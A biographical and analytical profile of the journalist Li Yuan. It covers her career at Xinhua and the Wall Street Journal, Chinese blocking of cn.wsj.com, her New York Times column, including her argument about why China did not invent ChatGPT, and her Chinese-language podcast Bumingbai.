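# Li Yuan, New York Times columnist on China and technology

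## Who is Li Yuan, and what did she do before The New York Times?

Li Yuan (袁莉, Yuán Lì) is a Chinese-born journalist who writes The New New World, a New York Times column on China. She also hosts Bumingbai, an uncensored Chinese-language interview podcast. Before the Times hired her in 2018, she spent 14 years at The Wall Street Journal, where she ran the paper's Chinese-language website while China repeatedly blocked it. She began her career at Xinhua, China's state news agency.

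Her family name is Yuan. It comes first in Chinese, as Yuan Li, and last in her English-language byline, and both forms are in use. The 21st Century China Center's *Li Yuan*, a short biography from the University of California San Diego, uses the byline order at the top and plain "Yuan" further down. The name of an artificial-intelligence researcher at Peking University, an assistant professor who leads a national AI project, also appears in both orders. Peking University's *Yuan Li*, his faculty page, uses one order in the heading and the other in the first line of the text. Because the columnist has written a good deal about Chinese AI, a search for her views on it can easily turn up the researcher.

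### From Yinchuan to Xinhua

Yuan comes from Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region in northwestern China. She traces her wish to become a journalist to 1980, when the Italian reporter Oriana Fallaci interviewed Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader. Fallaci asked him, "Will Chairman Mao's portrait above Tiananmen Gate be kept there?" Mao had died four years earlier. Two Times editors, Ellen Pollock and Pui-Wing Tam, called this a "no-no question" when they told the story in the staff announcement of Yuan's hiring, which Roush (2018) reprinted in full in *NY Times hires WSJ's Yuan as Asia tech columnist*. Yuan was born in 1971, so this is an adult's account of something that struck her when she was about nine.

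She went on to earn four degrees. Two were from Central China Normal University and the China School of Journalism. The other two, according to the Aspen Institute, were master's degrees in journalism from Columbia University and in international policy and practice from George Washington University. The institute admitted her to the first class of its China Fellowship Program.

Yuan's first notable employer was Xinhua, which supplies Chinese newspapers and broadcasters with the official version of events. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, describes Xinhua as a state newswire that has grown into one of the largest news agencies in the world. Yuan edited international news at Xinhua's Beijing headquarters and reported from Thailand, Laos and Afghanistan. The postings are hard to date exactly, but by 2000 she was a correspondent in the Bangkok bureau.

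One morning that year she picked up the day's Asian Wall Street Journal, the Journal's regional edition. The front page had a long report about the persecution of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government had outlawed in 1999. It was a story that Xinhua was unlikely to carry. After reading the opening, she stood where she was until she had finished the piece. Then she sat down and wondered when she would ever be able to write an article like that.

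The writer was Ian Johnson, who won a Pulitzer Prize in 2001 for his China reporting. China Books Review (2024) notes that he has also written for the Times and The New York Review of Books. Yuan told the story in early 2025 at a live recording of her podcast in Amsterdam, in the Bumingbai episode *张洁平、Ian Johnson*. Johnson was one of her two guests, so she could be expected to introduce him generously, but she gave the exact city, newspaper and page. It is also on record that she and Johnson were colleagues at the Journal four years after that morning. The other guest, the journalist Zhang Jieping, suggested later that evening that without Johnson's article, or without the podcast, Yuan might have ended up as a comfortable media insider.

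### The Wall Street Journal

Yuan joined the Journal in New York in 2004 as a reporter on the American telecoms industry. According to a biography she supplied for *Li Yuan on China's Crisis of Confidence* (Kurosawa, 2024), her coverage included the early days of the mobile internet and the launch of the iPhone. She then wrote a column for WSJ.com, and in 2008 moved back to Beijing as editor in chief of the Chinese-language edition, cn.wsj.com.

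In 2015 she returned to writing, with a weekly column on Chinese technology called China Circuit. In the announcement that Roush reprinted, Pollock and Tam said she had written about apps that were popular in the Chinese countryside but unknown outside it, China as a test laboratory for retail, with its shops without staff, and sexual harassment and discrimination against women in Chinese technology companies. She had also covered the state's reach into those companies, through censorship and Beijing's push to own direct stakes in them.

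Benton Institute's *Li Yuan*, a collection from an American communications-policy organisation, summarises one of her Journal pieces about what she called the Chinese internet's "race to go low". User growth in messaging, search, news and video had fallen to single digits, and the online population had grown by only 5 to 6 percent a year since 2014, slightly faster than in mature economies. But many Chinese people were still offline, so companies went after customers who were older, poorer and further from the big cities.

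In another piece she explained how Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the dominant companies in search, e-commerce, and games and social media respectively, bought start-ups or took minority stakes in them. They did this to avoid missing any big trend and to build a web of services around their main businesses. Facebook and Google's parent company did the same, but Yuan thought the combined weight of the three Chinese companies was hard to match.

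Yuan's business coverage dealt with politics more and more directly. On 30 October 2017, days after a Communist Party congress had confirmed Xi Jinping's dominance, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Tim Cook of Apple and other executives met him at the Great Hall of the People. Yuan concluded that American technology companies needed to rethink their relationship with China at once, because the Party now came first. She had also reported on draft rules for children's online safety, which would have made game companies lock out players under 18 between midnight and 8 a.m. Industry experts told her that strict enforcement could force foreign companies to use Chinese censorship software that they did not control, which might give the Chinese authorities a back door for surveillance.

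The Times editors wrote that Chinese internet entrepreneurs and investors, including Kai-Fu Lee, called her the best technology columnist in Asia. This praise is unlikely to be balanced, since it appeared in a hiring announcement and came from the industry she covered. But it does suggest that her sources kept talking to her even when she wrote about harassment and state control.

### Blocked in China

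As editor of cn.wsj.com, Yuan had to deal with the Great Firewall, the Chinese state's system for blocking foreign websites inside China. China also censors sites that operate within the country, where a large staff deletes offending posts and articles. Officials couldn't delete anything from the Journal's Chinese edition because its servers were in the United States, so they could only block access to individual pages or the entire site. According to the South China Morning Post's *Wall Street Journal's Chinese version site blocked in China*, they had blocked particular articles ever since the edition started in 2002, but rarely the whole site.

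That changed at the start of August 2013, when cn.wsj.com became unreachable in China while the Journal's English site stayed open. China had already blocked Bloomberg and The New York Times in 2012, after both published investigations touching on senior leaders. The Next Web's *Wall Street Journal becomes latest international news site blocked in China* (2013) drew on data from GreatFire, an activist group that tests which websites the firewall blocks. GreatFire tested the address only once a month, so the block may have begun some weeks before anyone noticed it. The block was over by 7 August, and the reason for it never became clear. A news-agency report of 5 August, *Wall Street Journal's Chinese version blocked in China* (2013), left open whether it was intentional.

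The next block had a more obvious cause. On 14 November 2013 The New York Times reported on business links between JPMorgan Chase and former prime minister Wen Jiabao's daughter, who worked as a consultant under the name Lily Chang. By the following day China had blocked the Chinese-language sites of both Reuters and the Journal. The Baron's *China blocks Reuters' Chinese website* (2013) cites several media organisations that connected the two events. PBS NewsHour's *Cyber-activists find weak spot in China's internet censorship apparatus* (2013) adds that both sites had published the Times's findings. The English sites again remained open, which suggests that the censors worried mainly about what people could read in Chinese.

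This block lasted about seven weeks. The American public-radio organisation PRI (2014) reported that readers in mainland China found both sites working again over the first weekend of January. A Journal spokeswoman confirmed this to the journalism institute Poynter (*Wall Street Journal and Reuters confirm China has unblocked sites*). In the same weeks, Beijing granted visas it had been withholding from foreign reporters, and PRI wondered whether the government was softening towards the foreign press.

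China blocked the Journal's Chinese site again on Saturday 31 May 2014, four days before the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and blocked the English site the following Monday, according to Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, as cited in Time (2014). China cut off Google's services at about the same time. GreatFire attributed the blocking of the Journal to its own coverage, since the Chinese site had run several items about the anniversary on its front page. Reuters's Chinese site had run none and stayed accessible. The Journal's Chinese edition was still blocked at the end of September.

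### The quarrel with GreatFire

On Sunday 28 September 2014, thousands of people demonstrated outside the government headquarters in Hong Kong to demand more democracy. The Journal's English site led with the story. GreatFire took screenshots of several news sites at about the same time that day. The front page of the Journal's Chinese site, cn.wsj.com, had articles on China-India relations and Chinese economic growth, but nothing about the protest. The Chinese editions of The New York Times, the BBC, the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post all gave it headlines. In *Reuters Chinese and Chinese WSJ self-censor on Hong Kong democracy protest* (2014), GreatFire accused Reuters and the Journal of censoring themselves. It suggested that the Journal's Chinese site was trying to make up for its defiance in June.

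Yuan replied on Twitter the next day. She told one commentator to call her and check the facts if he could not read Chinese. She also asked whether GreatFire knew that China had been blocking her site for four months, implying that a site with no access left to lose had no reason to censor itself. She posted a list of the site's articles on Hong Kong and asked for a correction. Gerard Baker, the Journal's editor in chief, complained that two well-known writers, James Fallows and Ian Johnson, had casually impugned the paper's integrity. Johnson had written the article that struck Yuan so strongly in Bangkok.

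GreatFire stood by its accusation in *Wall Street Journal Chinese denies self-censorship* (2014). It pointed out that its original post had described the block in the second paragraph, and suggested that Yuan had not read it. It also argued that a blocked news site can still be tempted to censor itself, citing Bloomberg, which critics had accused of holding back articles that might anger China after China blocked its site and put pressure on its business there. Only one article on Yuan's list covered the protest itself, and the site had published it at 7:54 on Monday morning, after GreatFire's accusation. The others covered the background, such as a 9 September piece on plans for a protest in October.

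Some readers and Journal employees had suggested to GreatFire that the site was simply short of translators on a Sunday before a holiday. GreatFire measured a gap of 25 hours and 46 minutes between the English report and its Chinese version, which it found unbelievable for a story that led the news around the world. When the site had important news to translate, it usually posted a short notice first, promising a detailed report later. GreatFire found 83,500 instances of this through a Google search, but the site had posted no such notice for the Hong Kong story.

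The question is fair, and Yuan's replies on Twitter did not answer it. GreatFire had good evidence that the coverage was late, but it could only infer the motive. The site certainly had something to gain from pleasing Beijing. GreatFire noted that mainland readers had regained access to the South China Morning Post's Chinese site that August, the same month the newspaper's owners met Xi Jinping. But Yuan had put Tiananmen on her front page in June and, by GreatFire's own account, lost her mainland readers because of it. The site's first report appeared just before eight on a Monday morning, which fits a response to public criticism and staff returning to work equally well. Understaffing or poor news judgement seems at least as likely as deliberate silence.

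Reporters Without Borders sided with GreatFire in *Foreign media censor own coverage of Hong Kong protests* (2014), published on 3 October, and mentioned the denials by Yuan and Baker. The article adds little independent evidence. It says that Reuters's Chinese site ignored the protests for at least 48 hours, but GreatFire itself had found a Reuters report there on the Monday morning, about 30 hours after the Journal's first story in English. Neither side seems to have conceded anything afterwards, and no later finding appears to have settled the matter.

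### A name on Weibo

While she was editing the Chinese site, Yuan also became known in her own right on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service similar to Twitter. From about 2009 to 2012, it was the liveliest public forum in the country. Jeremy Goldkorn, who ran a website in Beijing in those years, interviewed her in December 2022 for *After the protests, a glimmer of hope*. He remembered her as something of a "Big V", the Chinese nickname for a prominent commentator with a verified account. This is only his recollection, and he gave no follower counts, so it is hard to tell how prominent she was.

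Yuan acknowledged to Goldkorn that Weibo deleted posts. In those years a user might lose a post, but a decade later, she said, the police could lock someone up for five days over a remark about a traffic officer. The change came while she was still running the Journal's site. The Journal's *China Intensifies Social-Media Crackdown* (Chin and Mozur, 2013) reported that the authorities had detained or interrogated several of the best-known users, warned others to watch their words, and widened the criminal law to make it easier to prosecute people for what they did online.

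Well before that, other users regularly attacked Yuan, she told Goldkorn, "just because I was a woman and I spoke out, and I had opinions." By the time of the interview, nationalist bloggers were calling her an anti-China force. She thought her years on Weibo had made her "quite thick-skinned", but the abuse still bothered her somewhat. She had learned to mute it, since there was not much else she could do.

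## What is her column "The New New World", and what has she argued in it?

Yuan left the Journal in the spring of 2018, after writing China Circuit for three years. On 27 April The New York Times announced that she would start in May as its first Asia technology columnist, based in Hong Kong. In the memo that Roush reprinted, Ellen Pollock and Pui-Wing Tam said that Asian technology companies were giving Silicon Valley serious competition, and that China and the United States were competing for dominance. Yuan had good sources across the region's technology industry.

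Yuan thought for some time before naming the column The New New World, after Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a 1932 novel about a society whose rulers keep people docile through conditioning and pleasure. China had changed its constitution in March 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay on as president after two terms, and Yuan felt that the country was leaving one new world for an even newer one that nobody had expected. She explained this at the Bumingbai recording in Amsterdam in early 2025, and added that the new new world had only really arrived that January, when Donald Trump returned to the White House.

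Yuan was living in Seoul by 2022 and in New York by March 2024. The 21st Century China Center describes the column as covering technology, business and politics in China and across Asia, but many of her pieces have little to do with technology. The Japan Times, which reprints some of them, lists 16 from January 2021 to February 2025. Only three are mainly about Chinese companies or the people who run them. Others deal with Russian propaganda in China, unemployed graduates, and the killing of a 10-year-old Japanese boy on his way to school. The Japanese editors may have preferred political columns, so the balance of topics across the whole column could be different. But Yuan's old subject had also become more political as the state tightened its control over the companies she covered.

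### How she reports

Yuan follows public opinion in China partly through slang. She told Kurosawa in March 2024 that even economists there cannot say how bad the economy is, so she watches for new expressions online. In the early 2010s people talked about "the Chinese dream", the belief that hard work would bring an apartment, a car and a college education for the children. After the pandemic began they wrote about "run", meaning to leave the country, and "lie flat", meaning to stop striving. Some young people called themselves "the last generation", meaning that they would have no children and the government would therefore have nobody left to bully.

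In December 2022 she told Goldkorn that she spent all her waking hours online, reading Weibo, the messaging app WeChat and whatever else she could find, and that she tried to talk to as many people as possible. Interviewing people in China had become harder since 2019, and even harder during the pandemic, but many of the young people who protested in late 2022 were eager to tell her everything.

This method is better for detecting a change in mood than for measuring it. People who post political jokes, or who agree to speak to an American newspaper, are probably more critical of the government than their neighbours. Yuan acknowledged this, telling Goldkorn "It's not scientific" before saying that many young people no longer felt alone in their views. She also said she did not know how online opinion affected the Communist Party's decisions, since the Party usually ignores it.

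### Columns on speech and secrecy

In early February 2021, thousands of people in mainland China joined Clubhouse, an American app for live audio discussions that the censors had not yet blocked. Yuan spent a weekend moving between chat rooms and later phoned some of the speakers. Cai Chongguo, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, had talked for about four hours and answered questions from thousands of listeners. He told her that in exile he had usually spoken to one or two hundred people, most of them not Chinese. In a room for people from the northwest, Yuan heard how the authorities were removing signs of Islam from Ningxia, her home region. An art historian who grew up there described what the authorities had done to a mosque he had drawn as a schoolboy.

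China blocked the app that Monday. In the column, which The Japan Times (2021) reprinted in full, Yuan concluded that Beijing stops such conversations because they undermine state media's caricatures of Hong Kong activists, Taiwanese people and the Tiananmen protesters. Her description of the mood is reliable. Human Rights Watch (2021) also reported that a Han Chinese participant was moved by an hours-long discussion of Xinjiang, the region where China has interned large numbers of Muslims. But Yuan went further, writing that "people in China" had proved themselves as creative and well-spoken as people in free countries. Clubhouse was then open only to iPhone owners with an invitation, so she was listening to a fairly privileged group. She told Kurosawa that she likes writing such columns because she wants foreigners to see that Chinese people do not follow their government blindly.

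Later that month she wrote about an anonymous person who keeps an online spreadsheet of people the Chinese state has punished for what they said. Some of them had questioned the official stories of "martyrs", people the Party honours for dying in its service. Yuan told Goldkorn that it was "unbelievable" how small the offences could be. The spreadsheet is firmer evidence than interviews because other people can check the cases, but it can only include punishments that became public.

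By 2024 she was writing about information that the state had stopped providing. China's premier had held a news conference after the annual session of parliament for some 30 years, and that March the government ended the practice. Officials screened the questions, and some news organisations refused to ask any on those terms, but Yuan still thought the event was useful. In 2020 the premier, Li Keqiang, said there that 600 million Chinese people had an income of around 1,000 yuan a month, then about $140. In Yuan's interpretation, which she gave to Kurosawa, Li said this because of tensions with Xi, who liked to talk about China's success against poverty.

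She linked the end of the news conference to other losses of public information. Journalists could no longer use an online database of court judgments or a large archive of academic papers, she said. In August 2023 the government stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had passed 21 percent, and later brought it back with a new definition that leaves out students. Yuan called this "data manipulation". Statisticians can defend the new definition, but the timing makes her suspicion reasonable.

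### The Cultural Revolution column

Yuan's column *Many Chinese See a Cultural Revolution in America*, from early March 2025, collects reactions to Trump's first weeks back in office from interviews, articles and social media. Elon Musk's young aides, who were dismantling parts of the federal government, reminded some Chinese people of the Red Guards, the young militants Mao used against the bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. Someone wrote "Beacon of democracy, 1776-2025" under a US embassy post on Weibo.

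Three Chinese-born American conservatives attacked the column in The Federalist's *The New York Times Compares Trump’s Presidency To The Chinese Cultural Revolution* (2025). Helen Raleigh, who writes for the magazine, objected that Trump had won an election and was cutting waste, while people who opposed Mao risked labour camps or execution. The Cultural Revolution was far more violent than Trump's presidency, and the magazine puts its death toll at up to two million. Another critic, Lily Tang Williams, complained that the Times had quoted a Peking University professor but none of the many survivors living in America. She also applied the comparison to her own opponents, saying that the United States was going through a cultural revolution led by the left.

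The critics treated the views in the column as the newspaper's own, which is a little unfair because Yuan was mostly reporting what other people thought. Her sympathies were clear enough, though. She wrote that Chinese people with democratic values were watching their role model tear itself down. At the Amsterdam recording, she said that America's richest people had knelt so quickly that Chinese people need not think of themselves as cowards. Her two guests disagreed about the comparison. Ian Johnson, whom she had quoted in the column, thought it was partly right because the United States was wrecking its own institutions without a war or an economic crisis to explain it. Zhang Jieping avoids such parallels because they discourage people from asking why something is happening.

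### "Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT"

Yuan's best-known argument about AI appeared on 17 February 2023, less than three months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hernández (2023) summarizes it in Spanish under her original title, *Why China Didn’t Invent ChatGPT*. A few years earlier, China had seemed ready to challenge the United States in AI. It had plenty of data, ambitious entrepreneurs and good scientists, and official policy encouraged innovation. The state had largely left the early internet companies alone because it did not understand how influential they would be. By the 2010s, WeChat and the payment service Alipay were outdoing their American equivalents.

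Then Beijing cracked down on the biggest companies and some of their founders so that nobody could rival the Party's influence over society. It took small stakes and board seats in some firms. Even Duolingo, a language-learning app, disappeared from Chinese app stores for almost a year while the company tightened control of its content. Censorship also made it harder to collect the varied text that chatbots learn from, and people in the industry joked that machines had to learn how not to speak as well as how to speak.

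Chinese companies and investors also blamed themselves for chasing quick profits. The crackdown made long-term projects even less attractive, and state-backed research did not fill the gap. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had built Wu Dao, which it presented as the world's largest model, but little came of it. Yuan quoted the Stanford economist Xu Chenggang as saying that innovation happens when people think freely and pursue their own interests.

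The column's account of the stakes, the app removals and the investment figures is reporting, but its claim that they explain why China fell behind is opinion, with thinner evidence. Britain, France and Japan have no Great Firewall, and they did not invent ChatGPT either. The column also seems to have given little weight to chips. Hernández describes American limits on chip exports as a possibility, though Washington had already imposed them in October 2022.

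### Was she right?

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Singer and Sheehan (2025) wrote in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that it put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, said training had cost only $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but the difference in resources was still large. According to Fortune (2026), private investment in AI was twelve times as large in the United States as in China.

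It is unclear whether DeepSeek changed Yuan's mind. The nearest clue is a column from late February 2025 about Xi's sudden friendliness towards business. She wrote that executives wanted a fresh start but had good reason to fear that Beijing would interfere more in the name of helping them. So a month after R1's release she still saw the state as a danger to Chinese companies, though she could also have decided that she had underestimated their engineers. She seems to have said little in public about AI safety.

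Her argument about censorship has held up least well. Marianne Lu, then a Stanford undergraduate, had already disputed the general idea some months after Yuan's column, in a South China Morning Post article titled *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu argued that censorship mainly affects public chatbots, while most of the economic benefit would come from industrial systems, such as a Huawei model that helps prevent accidents in coal mines. She added that Chinese technology companies had years of practice in filtering content. Lu expected a shortage of advanced chips and the loss of top researchers to America to matter more than censorship.

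DeepSeek's success went further than Lu's argument, because it came with a chatbot for the general public, which she had thought censorship would constrain. The chatbot avoids questions about Tiananmen but still attracted users around the world. UTS ACRI's *DeepSeek’s success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* (2025), an Australian commentary, asked whether a Chinese AI tool could be truly competitive without solving the problem of censorship. Such a tool evidently can be competitive, at least for coding or mathematics.

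Yuan's argument about state control is harder to judge, because the policy changed soon after she wrote. Singer and Sheehan date the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022. After ChatGPT came out, Chinese leaders saw that their industry had fallen behind, and the economy was in serious trouble. In April 2023 regulators drafted rules that would have required AI companies to guarantee that all their training data was true and accurate, which is practically impossible. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. This suggests that Chinese officials shared some of Yuan's diagnosis. DeepSeek rose after the policy had softened, so its success doesn't show that the crackdown was harmless.

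In *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind rejects the broader idea that innovation depends on political freedom. She argues that the Party has learned to control people with subtler methods than mass violence, while opening up the parts of the economy that produce new technology. It has also spent heavily on universities, and most of DeepSeek's engineers studied in China. Chinese firms lead the world in solar panels, electric cars and consumer drones, and the country ranks tenth in the Global Innovation Index. Lind sees the crackdown as one of the periods of tightening that such a system goes through, and notes that Beijing has eased off since 2023. Her theory is hard to disprove because it fits both repression and relaxation, but her examples are enough to show that an authoritarian state can innovate.

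Xu has not changed his position. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) accept that a party-state can concentrate resources and produce an occasional success such as DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik. But they say an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations and customers who can pay for them. China has weak demand, falling prices and too much industrial capacity. They also point out that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while the leading Chinese models each had between 10 and 150 million monthly users, who often paid little or nothing.

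Xu was one of Yuan's sources in 2023 and helped to shape the argument he restates here, so his agreement adds little independent support. Guo and Xu also claim that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. Imperial Germany, which led the world in chemicals before 1914, does not fit this claim easily. In their strongest figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's computing power and China has 15 percent. But they blame this gap partly on American export controls, so it is poor evidence about the effects of Chinese politics. Their argument about weak demand is more convincing, and DeepSeek's success does not refute it.

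In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They are some months behind the best American models, and Chinese developers have far less computing power. Yuan's explanation of why China was behind in early 2023 was plausible, but it would have been a poor guide to where China stood two years later. Her worry about the state could still prove right in another way. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* in mid-2026 that the Chinese authorities had reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to Chinese AI. If the authorities go ahead, they will be putting control ahead of Chinese companies' growth abroad.

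### TikTok and American policy

Yuan discussed American policy with Kurosawa in March 2024, just after the House of Representatives had passed a bill to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app, TikTok. She had little sympathy for Beijing's complaint of protectionism. China had shut out Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and she used to joke that Airbnb was the biggest American internet company there, until it left in 2022. She thought Beijing would use a ban to tell its own people that America was less free than it claimed. She considered TikTok much less important strategically than Huawei, the telecoms company that Washington had already restricted, but said ByteDance had "a lot of explaining to do" about its relationship with the Chinese government.

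In the same interview she warned that the United States "shouldn't make policies based on blown-up fear". Foreigners often credit Beijing with a grand strategy, she said, when it just has nobody to stop it from doing what it wants. She agreed that China was a competitor in many respects, but expected its economy to keep slumping and many of its professionals to leave. Ten months later DeepSeek showed that China could compete at the forefront of AI despite a weak economy. That undercuts part of her reasoning, although a government can overestimate a successful rival as easily as a declining one.

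## Why did she start the Bumingbai podcast, and how does it work?

In the spring of 2022, China was still trying to suppress every Covid outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing, a policy known as zero-Covid. The authorities shut Shanghai's 26 million residents in their homes for weeks, and even rich people had trouble getting food. Yuan wrote columns about the lockdown from Seoul. She told Kurosawa that she cried over what people in Shanghai were posting, and that nearly everyone she talked to from the city wanted to leave the country.

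Yuan started Bumingbai that May, during the lockdown. She told Goldkorn that she felt depressed and angry, and wanted to do something for the Chinese public as well as writing in English. By then, she said, the authorities had killed off most of the decent Chinese publications, and many of those left were no longer what they had been. She wanted younger people in particular to see what a normal news outlet was like, with direct questions and all kinds of opinions about the same event. At the Amsterdam recording more than two years later, she described her mood when she started the podcast in much the same way.

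Li co-founded the podcast with Chinese journalists working for Western media organisations, according to ChinaFile's *Bu Mingbai Podcast* (2023). ChinaFile does not name them, perhaps because they or their families could get into trouble in China. The podcast's name means "I don't understand", and its slogan invites listeners to join a search for truth and answers.

### Long conversations in Chinese

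Most episodes are interviews, which the podcast publishes as audio, video and a full transcript. The Amsterdam recording lasted 50 minutes, and a live programme on New Year's Day 2026 ran for more than an hour and a half. The guests include scholars, writers and people with no public profile. Yuan told Goldkorn that many young listeners wanted to hear from experts, but that she also enjoyed talking to ordinary people, especially young people.

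She finds it "liberating" to speak in Chinese. In her column, she has to tell readers who the former Chinese leaders Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao were. If she mentioned the "Three Represents", the political doctrine associated with Jiang, explaining it would take 100 or 200 words. Her podcast audience already knows this, so she can go straight to the subject and ask many more questions than a column has room for.

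Each job also provides material for the other. On 29 November 2022 she published a column and a podcast episode about the protests then spreading across China, and she did the same on 9 December.

### An arrested protester

The podcast had already covered a smaller wave of protest. That October, a man had hung banners on a Beijing overpass, and Chinese students abroad demonstrated in support of him. Yuan discussed the students' protests in Episode 23 with a woman in London who called herself Kathy, according to *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium*, a China Heritage series of essays and translations edited by the scholar Geremie Barmé.

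Then, on 24 November, an apartment fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many Chinese people suspected that Covid restrictions had kept the victims from escaping, which the government denied. Crowds protested in Shanghai and other cities, many holding up blank sheets of white paper. Yuan wrote on Twitter that she would like to talk to people who had protested in Shanghai the night before. She later told the panel in Asia Society's *China Reporting in Exile* that the number of replies overwhelmed her.

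Her guest on 9 December was a young woman Shanghai police had held for about 27 hours. They had drawn her blood, scanned her irises, taken her phone and made her undress for a body-cavity search. She was still frightened, but she wanted other people to know what to expect. China Heritage published part of the interview in Barmé's translation, alongside the Chinese text.

She lay aching on the bare floor of the police station and had panic attacks. The police brought in a 17-year-old boy after her. She got home at seven or eight in the morning and slept all day. Her parents believed in keeping quiet and making money, but she had talked to her father about politics for so long that he now argued with his colleagues.

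Yuan asked why she had gone out. The woman answered, "It's our duty", a phrase protesters were using in English, and explained that the people who had died in Urumqi could no longer speak. Yuan asked whether she was protesting mainly about the lockdowns or about something more complicated. The woman said everybody had different demands. Some wanted to go to the cinema and some wanted freedom, but they all wanted to overthrow the same thing. Yuan asked what they wanted to overthrow. The woman said it was totalitarian rule and a leader who could change the constitution and stay in office without limit. Her own main grievance was about speech. Weibo had closed eight of her accounts without telling her which rule she had broken.

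These questions were good because they led from a slogan to a specific political complaint. But Yuan was also very sympathetic. She suggested that the experience had left her guest "traumatized", and the woman agreed. When the woman complained that officials kept changing their story about hostile foreign forces, Yuan quoted George Orwell's "War is peace" and added that the people in power saw nothing wrong with themselves.

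The interview is strong evidence of how the police treated one detainee, but much weaker evidence of what the crowds wanted. Yuan's appeal on Twitter could reach only people who knew how to get round the firewall, or who had friends who did. She told Goldkorn about another Shanghai protester who disliked the more radical slogans, such as those against Xi and the Party, but had still enjoyed shouting. Chuang's *Beyond the White Paper* (2023), an interview about the "social elite" in the Shanghai protests, points out that China had seen many other protests over the previous year, some of them more confrontational and possibly larger. Li Ying, an activist known online as Teacher Li, told Yuan in an interview on the first anniversary that people had protested in 2022 about a range of social issues besides zero-Covid, according to China Heritage's summary.

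Several of the young protesters Yuan interviewed told her that they used to dismiss Hong Kong's protesters as "wasted youth" and believe that foreign newspapers had invented the camps in Xinjiang. Now they were watching documentaries about Hong Kong to learn how to hide their identities. The government announced the end of zero-Covid on 7 December, two days before the episode came out. Yuan said the protesters felt they had won, but most had decided to lie low.

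### Money, nostalgia and an argument about democracy

Many later episodes are about the economy and how it feels to live through a slump. In 2025, social media in China filled with nostalgia for the boom years, and hashtags on the theme drew more than ten billion views. For *人们为什么怀念“经济上行期的美”?*, which asks why people miss that time, Yuan talked to four ordinary people. They included a 29-year-old man who had left a big technology company in Shanghai and moved to Berlin, and a woman born in the 1970s who had started a business in 2011 without imagining a downturn. Yuan warned at the start of the episode that the boom had left many people behind and that the memories might be partly imaginary.

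In June 2026 she interviewed young people who put their savings into American shares. Chinese regulators had just punished three online brokers that let people buy these shares, and new rules covered overseas investment by individuals for the first time. One guest, Stephen from Guangdong, had lost 100,000 yuan on Chinese shares soon after graduating and then avoided the stock market for seven or eight years. In her introduction to *中国人为什么要千方百计买美股?*, Yuan said that such investors wanted independence and an escape from political pressure as well as a profit. That may be true of the people she interviewed, but a rising fund can also attract people who have no political motive.

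Her guests do not always share her gloom about China or her anger at Beijing. In *Victor Shih:贸易战会引发中国的财政危机吗?* (2025), the political scientist Victor Shih said Washington had backed down in the first round of that year's trade war. He thought Beijing had prepared well and would run into budget problems only if tariffs stayed high into 2026.

Lao An, an Italian filmmaker who has spent some 40 years in and around China, was more provocative. He and Yuan are old friends who worked together on *Challenging China*, a documentary about Chinese entrepreneurs, in 2014, when she was at the Journal. In *老安:一个意大利人对中国气呼呼的爱* he said that he used to resent the blocking of Facebook and Google, but now wondered why the whole world should hand its joys and sorrows to Mark Zuckerberg. He said China at least had its own equally bad social media. When Yuan said that she missed the old Beijing, he told her nostalgia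 was a bad habit. His one complaint about censorship was that his new book had lost a single entry, about how a lockdown stranded him in the city of Hohhot for about a month in 2022.

AI came up briefly in the New Year programme, *新年直播丨2026年,如何当好中国人?* ("New Year livestream: How to be a good Chinese person in 2026?"). A listener named AI, renewable energy and the trade surplus as areas where China was doing well despite its weak economy, and asked whether the Chinese model might defeat democracy. Liu Zongkun, a retired lawyer with a YouTube channel, thought people who asked this did not understand democracy. He said America had been through a civil war and the riots of the 1960s, and its present troubles were minor by comparison. Yuan objected that the listener was writing out of fear. She had recently wondered herself whether everyone would end up living in Xi Jinping's world, so she sounded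 less certain of China's decline than she had in 2024.

### Getting past the censors

China blocked the podcast's website after the second episode, and the podcast's name became a sensitive word on the Chinese internet. Listeners in China can still reach it with software that bypasses the firewall, and they share recordings in WeChat groups. Ian Johnson told the Asia Society panel that these groups have a sort of rule that members post the recording without writing anything about it, so the censors have no words to look for.

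According to ChinaFile, people in 199 countries had listened to the podcast by May 2023. This count is a poor measure of audience size, because a single listener is enough to add a country. It is an even poorer measure of listening in China, because people there who use a virtual private network can be counted as listeners in Japan or the United States. In early 2025 Yuan put the podcast's YouTube following at nearly 300,000, a better measure of its reach.

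The podcast had about 400 paying members at the time, or roughly one for every 700 followers. Yuan said in Amsterdam that she wanted the audience to support it, but that raising money was very hard. She did not want to complain too much, because she had a full-time job and did the podcast part-time, while young people running small groups often had no money at all. She thought fear was an important reason people did not give. Her guest Zhang Jieping partly blamed the groups themselves, which tend to assume that a good cause will win support without much persuasion. Civic groups in Hong Kong used to raise money with sponsored runs and hikes, and Yuan said she should have collected for Bumingbai when she ran a recent half-marathon in Paris.

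Other Chinese journalists abroad have less security. Yamei, a young reporter who still works in China and kept her face hidden during the New Year programme, talked about the 2025 closure of Voice of America, Radio Free Asia and other outlets that had published in Chinese. Outlets abroad had also largely stopped hiring reporters living in China because of the danger to them. She understood why, but this left people who wanted to report from the scene to take the risk on their own. Yuan's salary from the Times protects Bumingbai from this sort of collapse, but it also makes the podcast dependent on one person's spare time.

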